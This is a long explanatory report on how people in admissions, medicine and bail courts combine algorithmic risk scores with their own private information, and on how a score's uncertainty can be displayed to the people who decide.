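Colleges, hospitals and courts often show a score to the person who makes the final decision. They hope the model will handle the recorded data consistently and the person will add information the model lacks, such as a letter or a conversation with a patient. Studies in medicine and bail show that experts often have useful extra information, but many combine it badly with the score. In college admissions, a large field experiment found little sign that decisions depended on which of two scores the staff saw.

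### What a reader has to get right

A reader can improve on a score only by using information that predicts the outcome and isn't already reflected in the score, and by giving that information the right weight. In group A of the 30% example, 75% of the applicants who would do well have strong files, compared with about 3.6% of the others, so a strong file multiplies the odds of doing well by 21. A score of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by 21 gives 9 to 1, or 90%. In group B, a strong file should leave the odds unchanged.

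Readers can also count the same fact twice. Suppose an applicant's high grades have already raised the score from 10% to 30%, and a teacher's letter only praises those grades. The reader should stay at 30%. A reader who treated the letter as new evidence as strong as the grades would go up to about 62%.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a mathematical model of people who combine private information with AI advice. In the model, the effect of the advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

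### Testing whether experts know something extra

Researchers have known since the 1950s that simple formulas often predict better than experts. But an expert who is less accurate overall can still know something the formula leaves out. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such knowledge in *Auditing for Human Expertise*.

Suppose a doctor sees two patients with identical recorded inputs, hospitalises one and sends the other home, and only one of them turns out to need hospital care. If the doctor's decisions reflect nothing relevant beyond the recorded inputs, the doctor should be right in about half of such pairs. Pairs in which both patients had the same decision or the same outcome can't be used to test this, because swapping the decisions would not change the number of mistakes.

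This test could distinguish the two groups in the 30% example, which standard uncertainty estimates cannot do. Suppose a reader accepts only applicants with strong files, and consider pairs in which the reader accepts exactly one applicant and exactly one would do well. The reader would be right 81 times out of 82 in group A, but only half the time in group B.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine inputs, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted a patient as needing hospital care if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. Of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 44 were informative, and the doctors were right in 42 of those, a result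 that guessing would match less than once in a billion attempts.

Yet the doctors' decisions were arguably worse than a simple rule based on the score.

| Who goes into hospital | Share of all patients hospitalised | Share hospitalised among those who needed it | Share sent home among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 86% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
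| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors may have known, for example, that a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out. A model with medication records might capture the same information, so the test shows only that the nine inputs are not enough. The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes, because urgent treatment to stop bleeding takes place in hospital. Alur and colleagues argue that this effect is limited because different specialists decide on the treatment and the data include patients who had to come back.

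The test is harder to use for finding out which patients a doctor should see. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of these patients into groups with identical inputs. Even with nine inputs, there were 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. The researchers therefore looked for larger groups whose members differ on paper but whom no model of a chosen type can usefully tell apart. Formally, a group S qualifies if

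|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

for every model f of that type, where α is a small number. The covariance measures how closely the model's predictions follow the outcomes within the group. If it is close to zero for every model but the doctors' decisions still predict outcomes, the doctors are adding something. When the researchers used small decision trees as the type of model, seven groups were enough, and the doctors did add information.

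An expert can notice something that an algorithm misses even when both have the same input. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compares radiologists with eight algorithms that look for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. For 148 of 500 patients, all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung. The published percentages imply that they were right about 106 of these patients and wrong about 42. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, making 41 mistakes instead of the algorithms' 42. The radiologist's opinion was informative, but simply following it would have replaced false alarms with missed cases. The radiologists saw only the same X-rays as the algorithms, so their advantage came from reading them differently.

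### An experiment with two scores

These tests require an outcome separate from the expert's decision. An admissions model usually predicts the decision itself, so a college can't use it to check whether its staff were right. Researchers can still check whether the score changes what the staff decide.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) did this during the 2022 admissions cycle at a highly selective US university. For each of 19,545 applications, they calculated scores from two similarly accurate models and randomly chose which one to show. This use of predictive multiplicity avoided giving staff scores that the researchers knew to be too low, which would have been unethical.

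Both models were gradient-boosted decision trees that predicted admission. The researchers trained Model 1 on applicants in the regular round of the 2020–21 cycle, and added data from the 2019–20 cycle for Model 2. On later early-decision applicants, Model 1 had an AUC of 0.81 and Model 2 had an AUC of 0.82. The inputs included grades, activities, demographic data and essays, but not recommendation letters, counsellors' reports, or SAT and ACT scores.

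The admissions officers saw each score as a decile from 1 to 10, next to the full application, and did not know which model had produced it. The university told them to treat the score as a rough guide to where to direct their attention. It did not automatically admit or reject anyone based on the score.

The models gave different deciles to 73.2% of applicants, or 14,305 people. The average gap across all applicants was 1.5 deciles, and the models disagreed most about applicants in the middle of the range. Some of the disagreement reflects real changes in admissions between the two cycles, not just chance differences in the training data. For example, Model 2 rated applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college about half a decile higher on average.

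When an applicant's two scores differed, the random choice determined whether the officers saw the higher or the lower one. Lee and colleagues compared the admission rates in the two cases.

| Model with the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.3 |
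| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.6 |
| Either | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.4 |

The overall difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 and a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. A difference this large could easily arise by chance.

### What the null result rules out

The result makes it unlikely that officers simply followed the score, but it does not rule out an influence large enough to matter to applicants. About 4% of the applicants in this comparison got in, so an increase of 1.1 percentage points would raise an applicant's chance by about a quarter. If officers saw the higher score for half of the 14,305 applicants, the best estimate is that about 30 more people got in as a result, with an interval from 16 fewer to 76 more.

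If the score influenced officers, we might expect a larger effect when the two scores were further apart. The table below combines the published admission rates for each gap.

| Gap in deciles | Applicants | Admitted with higher score shown | Admitted with lower score shown | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% | 1.2 |
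| 3 | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 462 | 0.4% | 4.7% | −4.3 |
| 6 | 164 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern, but their breakdown subtracts the admission rates in the wrong order for applicants whom Model 1 rated higher, which reverses the sign of those differences. With the signs corrected, applicants whose two scores were two to six deciles apart were admitted about 4.2% of the time with the higher score and 3.1% with the lower, a difference of 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.4.

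This is weak evidence that the score had an influence, because nobody planned the comparison in advance and the result at five deciles is strongly in the opposite direction, with about 1 admission against 11. But it casts doubt on the claim that the score made no difference even when the models disagreed substantially.

The overall result also has two possible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. Officers may have mostly ignored the score, or they may have used it but discounted small differences, knowing that a 6 and a 7 mean much the same. If a model made a large error, an officer who ignores the score would be unaffected, while one who discounts only small differences might be misled.

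Admission rates rose steadily with the score shown, and Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the score was a meaningful input to decisions. But the rates would have risen even if no officer had looked at the score, because the models were designed to predict such decisions from the same applications. A third group of applications with no score shown would have helped to determine whether the score influenced decisions.

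The experiment also tested only one kind of uncertainty. Neither model had the recommendation letters, so choosing between their scores could not show how officers responded to the missing letters. Officers who had read the letters may have had good reason to give the score little weight, but the experiment did not measure whether doing so improved their decisions.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

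An experiment in radiology comes closer to measuring this, because the researchers varied access to the missing input and compared each diagnosis with a standard. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists always had the X-ray and, depending on the case, also received an AI prediction, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an algorithm from 2019, used only the X-ray.

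The researchers measured how far each radiologist's stated probability was from a diagnosis (0 or 1) based on the average opinion of five specialists. Access to clinical history reduced this error by 4.0%. The specialists had also seen the history, so part of the improvement may reflect the radiologists having the same information as the specialists.

The AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists did use the predictions, moving their own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. With the predictions, they did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but worse when it was uncertain.

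To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own:

log-odds of the final answer = b × (AI evidence) + d × (log-odds of their own answer)

The AI evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. A person who combined the evidence correctly would give the AI evidence and their own answer a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1), and would count only what the AI added to their own knowledge. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own answer. They also behaved as if the two sources were independent, although both relied on the same X-ray.

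Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, would multiply the odds by four. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 30%. The right answer is 50% if the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, but still 20% if it has only detected a shadow the radiologist already considered. The radiologist's estimate is therefore too low in the first case and too high in the second.

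If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, seeing the AI's prediction could not make their decisions worse on average. Agarwal and colleagues calculate from the radiologists' actual behavior that it is usually better to leave a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. When missed diagnoses are very harmful, the best arrangement involves a radiologist in about half of cases, and in most of those the radiologist does not see the AI's prediction.

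People may give AI too little weight because they trust themselves too much. In a later fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people's overconfidence in their own information explained more of this underweighting than distrust of the AI did. The best policy in that setting was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

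### Judges who override a recommendation

Bail judges in many US courts receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain a defendant, and they can override the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether these overrides improve decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. They measured misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime before trial.

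A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, whatever their skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared that decision with releasing the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. The judge had detained some of those 80, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and lenient judges released some defendants whom stricter ones would have detained. The researchers used these differences to estimate the missing outcomes.

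On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than random choice in picking whom to release against the recommendation.

To see whether private information explained the difference, Angelova and colleagues trained a new model to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded data. The best judges made better decisions than this model, which suggests they used relevant facts outside the records. The weaker judges did worse than the model, so what they added was mostly noise. They gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious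 violent offence.

In a survey, the better judges said they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges said they put more on demographic factors such as race. The two groups had a similar number of years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Bail judges may also respond to a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. The admissions officers had no explicit recommendation, so officers at a college that issues one may behave differently.

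Other workers have used their discretion better. Lee and colleagues describe research on a child-welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also cite a 2025 study of student advising at Georgia State University, which estimated that advisers plausibly used information outside the algorithm to target about two-thirds of their interventions.

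### Giving every file the same weight

A reader with valuable information can still use it poorly by adjusting every score in the same way. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call one version of this "naïve advice weighting". People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

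In the 30% example, suppose a reader always takes the midpoint between the score and their own estimate. After reading a strong file in group A, the reader correctly estimates 90% but settles on 60%. In group B, the file is unrelated to the outcome and the score of 30% is right, but a well-written file leads the reader to estimate 50% and settle on 40%. The reader gives the score too much weight when the file is informative and too little when it isn't.

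Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Naïve weighting increased prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, apparently because it helped them see when their own information was new. In a third, encouraging participants to depart from the algorithm only because of private information reduced error by 34%. The participants' mistake resembles the radiologists' failure to separate new evidence from shared evidence, though the participants weren't admissions officers or doctors.

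An institution could also ask readers only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it didn't use, instead of asking for a complete forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes this approach and proves, in simplified models, that it leads to more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. A college, for example, might ask a reader how far a letter should move the score, so that the reader doesn't have to reassess the grades as well.

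### When reading helps and when it adds inconsistency

Reading reduces missing-input uncertainty when the file predicts the outcome and the reader can interpret it reliably. Otherwise, it can make decisions worse. With the payoffs used earlier (1 for admitting someone who does well, −1 for admitting someone who doesn't), a perfect reader in group A gains 0.2 per applicant. If the reader mistakes a share e of strong files for weak ones, and the same share of weak files for strong ones, the gain falls to

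0.2 − 0.8e

The gain is 0.12 at an error rate of 10%. It falls to zero at 25%, because half of the people the reader admits have weak files. In group B, even a perfectly consistent reader does harm by treating impressive files as evidence. If a quarter of the files look impressive and the reader admits those applicants, the loss is 0.1 per applicant compared with rejecting everyone based on the score alone.

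Berkeley's readers often disagree, which suggests that reader error is a concern in admissions. Disagreement alone doesn't show which reader is wrong, or whether either reader's rating predicts how a student will do. A college could find out by recording each reader's rating and later comparing the grades of students who had the same score but different ratings.

This comparison would cover only students who enrolled. If the college assigned files to readers at random, it could partly fill that gap, as the bail researchers did. Lenient readers would admit some applicants whom stricter readers would have rejected, and the college could use those students' grades to check whether rejecting them would have been right.

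## How should the score and its uncertainty be shown to those who decide?

A college should show its staff a frequency, such as "30 in 100", with a list of what the model did and did not use and an estimate of how often the unread material changes the result. A score or rank alone doesn't show whether an applicant's unread file could change the result. Nobody has tested the full combination in admissions, but experiments on its parts mostly support it.

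### What each format leaves out

The table shows how seven displays would look for applicants in the 30% example if the developers had trained the model on 100,000 past applicants from each group.

| Format | Group A | Group B | What staff can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 30% | 30% | Where the uncertainty comes from |
| Range from retraining the model | 29.7–30.3% | 29.7–30.3% | The effect of the unread file |
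| Range of scores after reading the file | 10–90% | 30% | How likely each end is |
| Decile | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | The success rate |
| Pool with its past record | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | The effect of the unread file |
| Coarse label | Low | Low | The success rate and the effect of the file |
| No score if the file matters | None | 30% | Group A's success rate |

An exact probability combines chance, limited training data and missing inputs in one figure. The range from retraining isolates the effect of limited training data, but staff could easily take a range as narrow as 29.7–30.3% to mean that the applicant's own chance is known precisely, when only the group's success rate is. The range of scores possible after the file is read reveals the effect of missing inputs, but staff might assume that the middle of the range is the most likely result. In group A, no file leads to a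 score between 10% and 90%.

Deciles don't work here because all 2,000 applicants have the same score. To put a tenth of them in each decile, the software would have to assign them at random.

### Deciles and pools

Even when scores differ, deciles hide how unevenly admission rates rise. Hansol Lee and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the model predicts that the college will admit 50% of the top tenth of applicants and 20% of the next tenth. The university admitted 11.7% of the applicants in their test data, so at these rates the average admission rate for the other eight tenths would be about 6%. Moving from decile 9 to decile 10 would add 30 percentage points to an applicant's chance of admission, while the eight steps from decile 1 to decile 9 would add at most 20 points in total. Staff who see only the deciles might reasonably assume that the steps are equal.

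A single decile also looks more definite than it is. In the 2022 field experiment by Lee and colleagues, two similarly accurate models often gave the same applicant different deciles.

Hansol Lee and colleagues recommend showing staff the admission rates for pools of applicants instead of individual probabilities, partly because they claim, as discussed earlier, that a probability makes sense only for groups. The practical reasons are more convincing. Staff who know that every pool contains both qualified and unqualified people are less likely to treat a score as a verdict. The college can also use the rates to set targets. Lee and colleagues suggest that it could try to double the admission rate in the lower pools, which would encourage staff to look for good applicants who don't fit the usual profile.

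Some psychological evidence suggests that people judge a case more cautiously when they think of it as one of a group. In *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) asked 75 basketball fans about upcoming games. Fans who read only that Chicago would play Detroit on 21 March gave Chicago a 72% chance of winning on average. Fans who also saw the dates of two more games between the teams gave Chicago a 63% chance of winning that same game. Across three match-ups, answers were 4 to 7 percentage points closer to 50% when fans saw the game as one of several.

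Grouping scores into pools discards information, but the average loss of accuracy can be small. Suppose the scores in the top pool are spread evenly from 30% to 70%. If staff use 50% for everyone in that pool, the average squared error rises only from 0.237 to 0.25. The loss is larger for some applicants. Those with scores of 31% and 69% look identical, while one with 29% falls into the pool below and appears to have a 20% chance.

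Staff can also still rank applicants by pool. Suppose the pools have admission rates of 50% and 20%, and someone picks one applicant at random from each. If the college admits exactly one of the two, there is a one-in-five chance that it is the applicant from the lower pool. Ranking by pool is reasonable for deciding which files to read first, but staff who have read both files should not use it as a tie-breaker, because the pool reflects only part of what they now know.

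The number of past cases should appear beside the rate. Each pool in the 2023 test data had 265 applicants, so an observed rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

### New York's three labels

New York City uses a coarse label of low, medium or high to show families the chance of an offer from most public high-school programmes. The city introduced the labels in 2024 for applicants choosing among more than 700 programmes, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC middle and high school admissions are changing* (2024). A high label means a 99% chance, a low label means a 1% chance, and about half of the students with a medium label should receive an offer.

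The predictions come from simulation. According to NYC Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer*, economists affiliated with MIT's Blueprint Labs re-ran the previous year's admissions match 1,000 times, slightly changing the pattern of applications each time. They counted how often students with each combination of characteristics received an offer from each programme. Dong and colleagues point out that this method accounts for the other applicants, which a standard machine-learning model does not. It works only when the developers know the admission rules, so a college with unwritten rules can't use it.

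One of the tool's inputs is a random number that the city assigns to each student and that many programmes use to break ties. Using it is like looking at the covered coin, since the draw was random but its result is now known. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about where other families will apply. *NYC Education Department developing tool to help applicants gauge high school admissions* (Shen-Berro, 2024) reports a concern that families would be upset to learn that a random number had put a school out of reach.

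The medium label is much vaguer than the other two. The city gives an average for the group but no cut-offs, so "medium" might cover students with a 20% chance as well as students with an 80% chance. If offers are independent, a student who applies to three medium programmes has an 88% chance of at least one offer when each chance is 50%, but only 49% when each is 20%. The labels are still useful for their main purpose of helping families include some safe choices. The city tells families to list programmes in their true order of preference, because the order doesn't affect their chance at any of the others.

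When there isn't enough information, the tool shows three dots, and families can look up who received offers the year before. It also makes no prediction for programmes that select by audition or by their own assessment. A college could similarly withhold a score when hard confidence is below a threshold such as 80%. This would remove the score in group A, where hard confidence is 75%, and keep it in group B. A rule based on disagreement between models would keep the score in both groups.

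Withholding the score makes sense only if somebody then reads the file. If nobody has time to read it, staff lose a reasonable estimate and may replace it with a worse one, such as their impression of the applicant's school.

### "Sure" and "chance"

The wording of a probability affects what people think it is based on. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, collected 965 expressions of uncertainty from two years of New York Times articles and compared words like "sure" and "confident" with words like "chance" and "likely". Speakers used words like "chance" in 71% of statements about the future but 45% of statements about the past. They also used them in 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic.

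Listeners interpret "sure" and "chance" differently. In one experiment, students read that one man was "70% sure" he would win a poker tournament and another thought there was "a 70% chance" that he would. They had to decide which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. Over ten such questions, students gave the answer the researchers predicted 7.8 times on average, compared with the 5 expected from guessing.

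Wording can also change how people weigh evidence. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students whether a friend called Tom had worn a cap the day before. The students learned how often Tom wore a cap, and they had either a vague or a clearer impression of having seen him in one. Those who completed "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the impression, while those who completed "there is a __% chance" gave more weight to how often he wore a cap. The average answers did not differ significantly between the two wordings.

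These students were making their own estimates, so we can only guess how the wording of a model's score would affect admissions staff. "The model is 30% sure" could suggest that the model has specific information about the applicant. "A 30% chance" more accurately refers to the group's record, but staff might conclude that there is nothing left to learn. That would be wrong in group A, so the display also has to show what information the model lacked.

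Stressing that the answer is knowable also carries a risk, because it may lead people to give more extreme probabilities. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked people about 12 subjects, from rainfall to the size of oceans, and found that their probabilities were further from 50% on subjects they considered more knowable. In another experiment, students predicted a series of Xs and Os. Some were told to look for a pattern and others were told that the order was random. They then estimated how likely one of two cities was to be hotter on a future date. The students who had looked for patterns gave answers that were on average 2.9 points further from 50% than those of the other students.

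More extreme answers were not reliably more or less accurate overall. To see why, Tannenbaum and colleagues divided the average squared error into three parts:

error = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

For the 12 subjects, calibration error was 0.006 among the judgements that people considered least knowable and 0.020 among those they considered most knowable. Resolution, which measures how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't, rose from 0.025 to 0.059. People therefore distinguished better between cases in the judgements they considered most knowable, but were also more overconfident. If a college tells its staff that the letters hold the answer, they may trust the letters too much, so it should also tell them how often applicants with strong letters do badly.

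### Numbers and vague warnings

An institution may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust its figures. Experiments suggest that this depends on how it expresses the uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed 1,122 people an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the estimate, a second also saw a range, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

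| Display | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| With a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| With a vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in the writers, while the warning reduced both. A second experiment replicated the fall in trust in the number, but not the fall in trust in the writers.

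In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on 10,519 people in 12 countries. The statistic was the share of older people with COVID-19 who needed hospital care. Adding a range slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. In a second study, ranges also had little effect when the numbers were forecasts. Vague warnings of uncertainty could again reduce both kinds of trust.

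A college should therefore say more than "this score is uncertain". But staff should trust a score less when an unread letter could reverse the decision, and the second van der Bles experiment suggests that showing a range may not lead them to do so. Halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they had no way to judge whether a range was wide. Admissions staff would probably find it easier to use a statement that reading the file moves one applicant in four across the cut-off.

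### Uncertainty in AI advice

Some professionals say they want different displays for different kinds of uncertainty. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) reports a survey of clinicians about AI systems that prescribe drugs. One scenario involved aleatoric uncertainty and another involved epistemic uncertainty, though the researchers did not use those names. In the aleatoric scenario, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15% wanted the AI to make no recommendation. In the epistemic scenario, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted no recommendation. The survey measured preferences, and the clinicians might not make better decisions with the displays they chose.

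More detail can also discourage people from checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with help from a language model. Marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more often, without helping them detect its errors. Marking the uncertainty of each stated relation led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they used the marks as a substitute for checking. Admissions staff could similarly treat an estimate of what the letter might contain as a reason not to open it.

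Showing a model's uncertainty as a frequency may work better. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites an earlier study in which this helped people judge when to rely on the model and reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

### A notice for one applicant

Suppose the programme in the 30% example used to admit everyone, so it knows how all its past applicants did. Its staff have also gone back and read a random sample of 400 old files from group A. A notice for a new applicant in that group could then read:

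> This applicant's score is 30 in 100. Of 1,000 past applicants with this score, 300 did well. The model used this applicant's grades and activities but not the letters or essays. Reading the file could raise the applicant's chance above the cut-off of 50 in 100. Of 400 similar files that staff read, 100 raised the applicant's chance to about 90 in 100, and 300 lowered it to about 10 in 100. Some uncertainty will remain after the file is read, since about 1 in 10 applicants with strong files did badly.

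For group B, the third paragraph would be: "Reading the file is unlikely to change the result. Staff read 400 similar files, and no applicant crossed the cut-off as a result."

The list of inputs may be the most useful part, because a similar list reduced people's errors in the product-demand experiments described earlier. It also takes the least work to write, since the developers already know what they left out. To write the third paragraph, staff must read a sample of files. A college that hasn't done this should state that it doesn't know how often reading a file changes the result.

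A selective programme would also need to warn staff that its record covers only the people it admitted. Staff with thousands of applications may ignore a notice this long, so a shorter version might be "30 in 100. Letters unread. 1 in 4 files changes the result."

A college could test these displays by randomly giving staff the full notice, the short version, a decile or no score. It could then compare which files they read closely and how well their admitted students did. Officers in the 2022 experiment saw every score in the same format, so its results can't be used to compare displays.

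### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that determine admission to educational institutions as high-risk. Article 13 requires the organisation that develops such a system, or has it developed, to give the college instructions for interpreting its output and using it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and known circumstances that could create certain risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and the input data it needs. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations and remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

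These duties concern the system as a whole. A provider could explain in a manual, rather than beside each score, that the model doesn't use recommendation letters. Article 13 does not specifically require an estimate of how much the letters would change one applicant's result.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in education and several other fields, National Law Review reports. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 13 and 14. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) adds that the postponement also covers the duties of organisations that use these systems, and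 gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards for complying with the Act. Providers and colleges must already support AI literacy among staff who work with such systems.
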